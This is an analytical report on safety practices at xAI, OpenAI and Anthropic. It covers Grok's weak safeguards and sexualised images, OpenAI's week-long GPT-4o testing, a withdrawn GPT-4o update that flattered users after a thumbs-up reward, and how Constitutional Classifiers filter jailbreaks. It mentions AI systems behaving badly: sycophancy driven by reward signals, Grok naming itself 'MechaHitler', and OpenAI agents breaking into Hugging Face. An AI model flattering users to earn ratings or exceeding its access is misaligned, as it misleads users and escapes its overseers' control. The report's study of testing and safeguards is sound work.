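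On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes Virginia's claim that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Both lawsuits draw heavily on press investigations, so they add less independent evidence than their length might suggest. But Virginia also cites xAI's own published instructions, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage.

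xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, rejects this picture. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports its reply that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. The company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also gone to court against people it accuses of making such images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the first of these cases, against a man in South Carolina, and points out that xAI was facing other lawsuits that put the responsibility on the company.

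### Did the small team cause the weak safeguards?

The two or three people in the Post's report were working on major harms like cyberweapons, so the small size of the team may not explain why xAI's safeguards failed. For those harms, the closest measure of results is FAR.AI's leaderboard, where Grok 4.5 was cheap to break. But FAR.AI ran its tests after xAI had started recruiting, and Google's model was also cheap to break, although Google DeepMind has many more safety staff.

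A second problem is that the people who ran xAI may have wanted weak safeguards. Managers who see restrictions as a nuisance will probably hire few people to build them and remove some that already exist. xAI would then have both a small safety team and weak safeguards, even if the size of the team made no difference.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays what two former xAI employees told The Verge. One said many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes the first calling safety a "dead org" at xAI. Both had recently left and may have had grievances. Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

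Musk also responded to criticism of xAI's staffing by saying that safety was everyone's job there, not that of a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either. He has a point about headcounts, but if everyone at xAI was responsible for Grok's safeguards, someone should have been able to act on the warnings from X's staff, who couldn't work out whom to call.

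Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, joined the company in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leadership position. According to Claims Journal, he says in a lawsuit that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those directives. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leadership. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that Kim told the New York City Council in October that he had raised concerns about Grok helping people make bombs and biological weapons. Kim said his boss replied that ensuring AI safety was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX manager at the hearing said she didn't know about the dismissal.

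Kim is suing for damages, so his account needs some caution, and it conflicts with what The Verge's sources said about Musk. If Kim is right, Musk asked for safety testing and didn't get it. In both accounts, someone with more power than the safety staff blocked them. Either way, hiring ten more people like Kim wouldn't have changed much unless one of them could overrule Ba.

### What a larger team could have changed

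If xAI had employed 30 safety staff in 2025, with no more authority than the two or three it had, they could not have restored the old rule on sexual material, cancelled Ani or delayed the December launch. They could have given more warnings, but management had already received several. In January, xAI put image generation behind a paywall within days of Ofcom's letter. That required a decision more than a large team, and xAI could have made it before launch.

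Other failures look more like the result of having too few people. xAI presumably didn't want its companion for minors to engage in erotic roleplay, and the fault appeared in long conversations, which take time to test. It also had no obvious reason to want Grok 4 to name itself after Hitler. A larger team could have found these problems, built a filter that recognises new abusive images, and given X's safety staff someone to contact. This work is product safety engineering, so people hired only to study cyberweapons wouldn't have helped much.

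xAI's permissive rules also made the engineering harder. Musk said that, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States, while it was supposed to obey the law in every other country. A filter that blocks all nudity only has to recognise nudity. Grok's filter has to distinguish a real person from an invented one and an 18-year-old from a 16-year-old, and then apply the right rule for the user's location. A company that allows more therefore needs more safety engineers to enforce the limits it keeps, and xAI reportedly had far fewer than competitors with stricter rules.

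The incentives didn't favour hiring safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Some of that growth may have had other causes, but the scandal didn't drive users away. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's growth while they spread.

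After the scandal, xAI started recruiting for its safety team, including for a job building models that detect abuse and threats to children. In principle, this allows a before-and-after comparison within one company. But the job advertisements don't show how many people xAI hired or whether they could block a launch, and regulators were making demands at the same time. The failures that investigators found later in 2026 could mean that the new staff were too few, had too little power, or hadn't yet had time to fix the problems they inherited.

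## OpenAI's GPT-4o launch: safety tests in about a week

OpenAI employs far more safety staff than xAI, and by 2024 it had a written procedure for dangerous-capability evaluations. But its testers had about a week to run those evaluations before GPT-4o launched in May of that year. The case is therefore more useful for studying the effect of deadlines than the effect of staff numbers.

The fullest account is a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the launch spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared retaliation. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, also spoke anonymously and gave a more favourable account.

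### A launch date set before the tests

GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new safety framework. The company's leaders chose a launch date in May, and before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet the date, and one insider said, "We basically failed at the process."

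The party invitation is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies book parties in advance, and the staff expected GPT-4o to pass. The fixed launch date matters more, because any delay in finishing the model shortens the time left to test it.

Nobody seems to dispute that the evaluations took a single week, but people disagree about whether that was enough. The preparedness representative told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

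The team had also tried to make up for the lack of time by spending the weeks before the launch on dry runs and having human evaluators in several cities ready to start, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the representative agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

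The fallback plan is the best argument in OpenAI's favour, because it let the company change the model without moving the launch date. The plan would have worked well if the tests had found a clear problem, but an ambiguous result usually calls for more tests, and the schedule had little room for them. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

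The single week covers only the evaluations under the framework. Red teaming lasted longer, according to OpenAI's system card as cited in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with help from an AI model. Red teamers had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May, and continued until late June. They spent some of those ten weeks on unfinished versions.

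### Days instead of months

Held said in July 2024 that OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later the Financial Times reported that testing time had shrunk. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the paper they'd had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a copy of a ZDNET article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months testers had for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The word "reckless" came from someone testing a model at the time.

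Some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to discover, according to a brief summary in The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*. If that's right, even a three-week test would have missed them, but the summary doesn't identify the dangers or explain the delay. GPT-4's testers also had to develop many of their methods during testing, and later teams could reuse some of that work.

"Days" wasn't accurate for every outside tester either. METR tested o3 and o4-mini before OpenAI released them in April 2025. miclchen quotes the system card as saying METR's work took 15 days, while METR itself wrote of "only three weeks", which it still considered short. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had tried the models only with simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It expected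 more effort would have produced higher scores.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Automation saves time on only some of the work. Suppose each round of testing takes one day of computing, followed by three days in which people read the results, work out why the model failed and improve the test. A team can complete one round in a week. If automation cuts the computing to an hour, the team can complete two. Six months without automation would allow 45. These numbers are invented, and the 45th round would presumably find much less than the second. But automation is unlikely to fit months of this work into days unless it also replaces most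 of the human analysis.

Hiring more testers has a similar limit. One group can test biology while another tests cyberattacks, and OpenAI's evaluators in several cities probably helped in this way. But the second round of a test can't start until the results of the first are in.

### What testers can miss in a few days

A poor answer to a dangerous request doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, because the model may need better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and it takes time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Such testers rely on public benchmarks and standard prompts because they usually lack the time to design new tests,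 build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong.

Charnock and colleagues also point out that too little time can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers can't rerun a surprising result or learn enough about its context. They assume a fixed number of testers, so in their comparison a longer test also means more hours of expert work. Their argument therefore doesn't show how far a company could compensate for a short test by using more people.

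Refusals can also hide what a model can do. Testers can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model, but it takes specialised data, experts and computing power. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

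These tests matter most when customers can fine-tune a model themselves, because they could fine-tune it in ways the testers hadn't. Charnock and colleagues note that customers could do this with GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service.

Companies also test checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and then keep changing the model. Later training might add a skill or make the model refuse less often, and the earlier test results wouldn't show the change. A former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that exact results for the released model may differ.

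A longer test doesn't automatically solve this. If outsiders need four weeks and the company keeps training the model in the meantime, their detailed results will describe an outdated version. To avoid this, the company has to stop changing the model while they test it, which usually delays the release.

OpenAI seems to have improved on this point. It told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it had run all the internal evaluations in GPT-5's system card on the final checkpoint. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about the results.

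### How long outside testers get

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies answering the AI Safety Index surveys reported the longest period of continuous access any outside tester had before release. They chose from ranges, so "more than two weeks" means between two and three weeks.

| Company | Model in the December 2025 survey | Longest access | Model in the July 2026 survey | Longest access |
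|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Grok 4.1 | Did not return the survey |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Apparently 3 to 5 weeks | GLM-5 | Commissioned no outside tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | GPT-5.5 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparently no answer | Claude Opus 4.7 | No answer |

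Testers had access to Grok 4, the model that called itself "MechaHitler", for five weeks, the longest in the table. xAI didn't name the testers, and the Future of Life Institute still advised it to allow more testing of future models than it had for Grok 4. The testers may have missed a fault that users found almost at once, but it seems more likely that they were looking for something else, since the survey asked about tests for dangerous capabilities.

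The same distinction may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, even though it had gone through two to three weeks of outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind gave its testers a version with the relevant safety filters switched off. That's a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it can't show whether the filters work.

Google DeepMind's answers need two further qualifications. Testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro started before the launch and continued after it, so only their interim findings could have influenced the release. And Google doesn't count Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new flagship under its safety framework, which may be why testers had less time with it. The company described the changes between the version it tested and the one it released as "very minor".

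In both surveys, OpenAI reported that outside testers finished after many of its own teams had started using the model. The testers' results could still affect the public release, but came too late to inform the decision on whether to use the model widely inside the company.

The longest access period also doesn't show how long the other testers had. miclchen lists several cases in which a company or tester disclosed how long the tester had.

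| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
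| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted 20 working days. They aren't a representative sample, because many companies and testers don't disclose their timetables, but they show that OpenAI isn't the only company with short tests. Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety of the companies in the index, gave the UK institute the shortest testing period in the table.

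A short testing period also limited what testers could conclude about Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Apollo recognised that it didn't know enough, but a company could easily have reported the same few days of work as a test that found nothing.

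### More time for some 2026 models

OpenAI seems to have given GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards more time than GPT-4o's. When it announced the model in June 2026, OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and hardening the system. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi quotes the system card's claim that the safeguard testing was already more intensive than for any earlier release. OpenAI didn't say how many days or staff the testing took, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

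The US government also slowed the launch. At its request, OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of trusted partners while it continued testing. The public release came about two weeks after the announcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI later delayed GPT-6 Astra as well.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the extra weeks of testing having helped, but it doesn't prove that they did, because OpenAI had also changed the safeguards and FAR.AI didn't attack a version that had been tested for less time.

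### Did the short tests let a flaw through?

There is no good public evidence that GPT-4o had a catastrophic capability that the week of testing missed. The insiders who spoke to the Post complained about the process but didn't claim that the tests had reached the wrong result, and they had expected the model to pass. GPT-4o's success on the biological task after fine-tuning shows that ordinary tests can underestimate a model, but success on one task doesn't mean the model could cause a catastrophe.

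OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4o, since a poor process often produces a good outcome when the danger is low. The risk is that a company concludes from this that a week of testing is enough and does the same with a more capable model. Longer tests may not be enough either. The Decoder quotes METR's view that testing capabilities before release isn't enough by itself to manage risk.

In the best-known complaints about GPT-4o, users and their families accuse it of agreeing too much and of replying harmfully to people in distress. (OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it was too flattering, but that was a later, separate release.) The preparedness team tested for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. A month of tests for biological weapons wouldn't have shown how the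 model responded to a lonely teenager over hundreds of messages. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had also tested long, emotional conversations.

### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam had been talking to ChatGPT since September 2024. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the case, reports that the parents accuse OpenAI of launching GPT-4o after removing safety protocols. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

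The parents' lawyers also accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market with weakened safeguards, according to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuits Over ChatGPT’s Safety Failures*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. The plaintiff in a later suit alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into one week (*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026).

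Part of this allegation matches the Post's reporting, but it isn't independent confirmation because the complaint quotes the same anonymous insider. The allegation also goes further than the Post, which confirmed the single week but didn't report that OpenAI had planned months of tests or that Altman had overruled anyone. The preparedness representative said the team had the full support of top executives. The allegation alone can't settle the point, though internal documents or testimony under oath could.

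OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. According to the repost, the company argues that he broke the terms of service, had struggled for years and ignored more than 100 warnings to seek help. His family's lawyers called the response "disturbing".

Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI rushed its tests, they would still have to show that this contributed to the harm. The Raines' own argument complicates that link, because they claim that Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI knowingly chose a warm, agreeable chatbot, its managers might have learned nothing new from further testing, though the lack of testing matters more if they didn't know. OpenAI also had four months between the launch and Adam's first conversations to test the model further and correct it, so the week before launch can't be the whole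 explanation.

The Raine case was heading for a jury trial in 2026, and no court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately. In December 2025 OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on which of Adam's chat transcripts to make public. A related suit over the death of another user, Amaurie, was joined with other cases in February 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. The Daily Journal reported that a federal suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut would not be halted, which lets the plaintiffs pursue their claims but doesn't establish that they are true.

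Plaintiffs have since extended the argument about testing beyond GPT-4o's launch. *Elizabeth Mall Complaint* (2026), which concerns the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, alleges that OpenAI had reduced its safety testing in the days and months before the attack. The Financial Times had reported much the same a week before the shooting, but its report focused on new models such as o3. The plaintiffs would therefore need to show that reduced testing affected the version of ChatGPT the gunman used.

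## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update: testers' doubts and good user ratings

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. When the model launched a year earlier, staff had complained that they had only a week for their tests. Some testers noticed that something was wrong with the 2025 update before it came out, but OpenAI released it anyway.

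OpenAI published two accounts of the withdrawn update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, is short and mostly lists planned fixes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, covers the training, the tests and the launch decision. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Later that year, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

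### How a new reward encouraged flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the model in the April update flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Part of the cause was a change in training. OpenAI first trains a raw model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Different signals reward correct answers, safe answers and answers that users like. The model's behaviour depends partly on how much weight each signal gets.

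The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also approve of answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences could favour well-written flattery. OpenAI believes its changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

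A signal can lose influence without anyone changing it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

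In this invented example, the flattering answer scores higher overall once thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total. The honest answer still scores higher on the main signal, by the same margin as before, but training now pushes the model toward flattery.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company initially thought that the changes may have caused the problem together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both explanations could be true. But if the combination caused the problem, OpenAI could have caught it only by testing the finished model for flattery.

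### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

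OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also ran what the company called a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talked to the model, HH, and judged how it felt to use. The team thought it felt off.

| Check | Result for the update | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | HH was among the top-scoring versions | Could block a launch, but mostly covered malicious users |
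| Offline tests of ability and personality, using fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| A/B test | Users liked it and came back more often | Decided the launch |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Did not stop the launch |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process | None |

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the Times that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss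 sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. But if the Times's sources are right, staff had already identified the problem that users complained about a few days later. That would have given the company a more specific reason to wait than the vague unease that managers overruled in OpenAI's account.

### Why the ratings won

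OpenAI describes the decision to launch the update as a choice between good test results and the "subjective flags" of expert testers. It went ahead because the users who tried the model had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the testers who had doubts. They needed numbers to stop a launch that good numbers had already justified, and they had none for flattery because the company had no test for it. OpenAI therefore counted the lack of evidence against the model in its favour, even though nobody had looked for that evidence systematically.

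The A/B test was also a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. If the model had learned to do this by flattering people, the flattery would also raise its scores in the test, so the good ratings were very weak evidence about whether the new reward had side effects.

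Returning daily is an ambiguous sign too. In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a symptom of loneliness rather than its cause, so the study doesn't show that more use is harmful. But it was a reason to be careful about treating more frequent use as proof of a better product. (Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.)

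Average ratings also show little about how an update affects a small minority. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would be 560,000 people, but even a severe effect on all of them would barely change the average rating.

The ratings may well have accurately reflected what most people liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but those users may not have been typical. If so, a larger trial would have produced the same result with greater confidence.

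### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. This was quick, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that such changes affect a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

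Monitoring after release therefore worked fairly well, and the company limited the full release to about four days. But ordinary users did much of the detecting. OpenAI said in its first account that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a short release exposed many of them to the update.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. An older version would have been less flattering, but OpenAI accepted this known fault because it didn't want to lose GG's measurable gains in mathematics, science and coding.

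The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Only a limited part of this harm can be attributed to HH, the April update, because the wider problem started earlier and continued for months. Altman had received the first strange emails from users in March, before HH existed. The update is still good evidence about how OpenAI made launch decisions.

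### The staff who noticed and the test nobody had to build

OpenAI already had staff who could spot the update's sycophancy, and its Model Behavior team did notice it. Other researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. In 2020, employees had debated the risks of chatbot companions after people became attached to Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

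None of this work was part of the launch process yet, and OpenAI admitted this about its research on emotional reliance. Its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. According to the Times, OpenAI was already working on a sycophancy test and sped up that work after withdrawing the update. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

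Hiring more expert testers would probably have made little difference, because even ten people reporting that a model feels off don't produce a measurement to compare with A/B test results. A few engineers assigned to measure sycophancy before the next update could have produced one. OpenAI seems to have been capable of this, since it published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 in August 2025, just over three months after the withdrawal.

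Testers with a veto would also sometimes block harmless updates, because people who examine every change closely will dislike some that turn out to be fine. OpenAI hasn't said how often that happened with earlier versions, and outsiders can't tell from this one case whether ratings are usually a better guide than expert impressions. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days without cancelling it, given the old and new models a hundred bad business ideas, and counted how often each one praised them. Managers would then have had a measure of the testers' concern to compare with the other results.

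### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or personality flaws, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would make that decision based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had mostly used hallucination and deception tests to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

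In sycophancy tests where a lower score is better, OpenAI reported 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to satisfy the scoring method as well as to flatter less.

OpenAI took longer to introduce tests for distress. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, describes the testing behind GPT-5 as "woefully inadequate". Its source is a legal filing by Adam Raine's parents, who are suing OpenAI, but the company itself acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that its measures of emotional dependency were still immature. OpenAI published the first results in October 2025 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The addendum reports that between August and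 October the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in hard mental health cases and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. By November OpenAI had made both tests part of its standard review before release.

OpenAI's standard tests check only the model's last reply in a conversation. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped evaluate GPT-5 praised its advice but told the Times that the model missed harmful patterns over long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user keeps talking and adapts to the model's replies, and OpenAI checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and its system card for an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 include the same kind of test.

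| Release | Compared with | Acceptable replies, emotional reliance | Acceptable replies, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 95.2% to 99.2% | 92.0% to 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% to 96.3% | 92.4% to 91.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 98.9% to 96.1% | 96.7% to 90.1% |

Only figures in the same row are fairly comparable, because OpenAI keeps changing the tests. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

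The self-harm score fell in all three releases. In August the drop was statistically significant, and the share of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. The new model still did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9% on the same test. OpenAI released the model, saying that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had given much the same explanation in March and May.

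This resembles the April 2025 decision, since a trial with real users again outweighed a warning from another test. But this time OpenAI was checking the trial for harmful replies instead of asking whether people liked the model, which gave it a much better reason to go ahead. Harmful replies are rare, though, so a small trial could miss an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 0.02% of an earlier version's replies would break its mental health rules. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 replies would contain about two violations. If the true rate doubled, it would contain about four, but chance alone would produce four or more roughly one time in seven even if the rate hadn't changed. The trials could have detected a real increase only if they were large enough, and OpenAI didn't give the size of the March experiment.

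The forecast came from another new method, in which OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model rewrite the final reply. The company can then see how the model behaves in ordinary conversations before release. Because the method replaces only one reply, it can't show how a conversation would develop if the model kept flattering the user.

Most of these tests also measure something narrower than the sycophancy OpenAI missed in April 2025. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that the mental health measures check only whether the model broke OpenAI's policies. A reply can follow every policy and still praise a terrible business plan. The cards for GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update have no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still test for it internally.

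OpenAI now requires new models of Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them widely, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It introduced this rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule is the clearest use of behaviour as grounds for stopping a model, but it addresses a different danger from ChatGPT's personality, where commercial pressure still works against such limits. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

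## Anthropic's Claude: strong safeguards for some dangers and weaker ones for others

Anthropic should be the clearest test of whether safety-focused companies ship better safeguards than their competitors. It has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, and its defence against biological weapons is one of the most heavily tested that any AI company has described. Yet in 2025 criminals used its Claude models for extortion, and a state-backed group used them for espionage. In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

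### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at Anthropic, introduced the filters that are the company's main defence against jailbreaks.

The method starts with a list of written rules called a constitution. The rules describe what the filter should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and similar topics it should allow, such as school chemistry. The allowed topics matter because a filter trained only on forbidden ones tends to block anything that resembles them.

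A helpful-only model then writes questions that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The team also adds ordinary harmless questions from contractors.

Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads a request before Claude answers it. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after every word fragment it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

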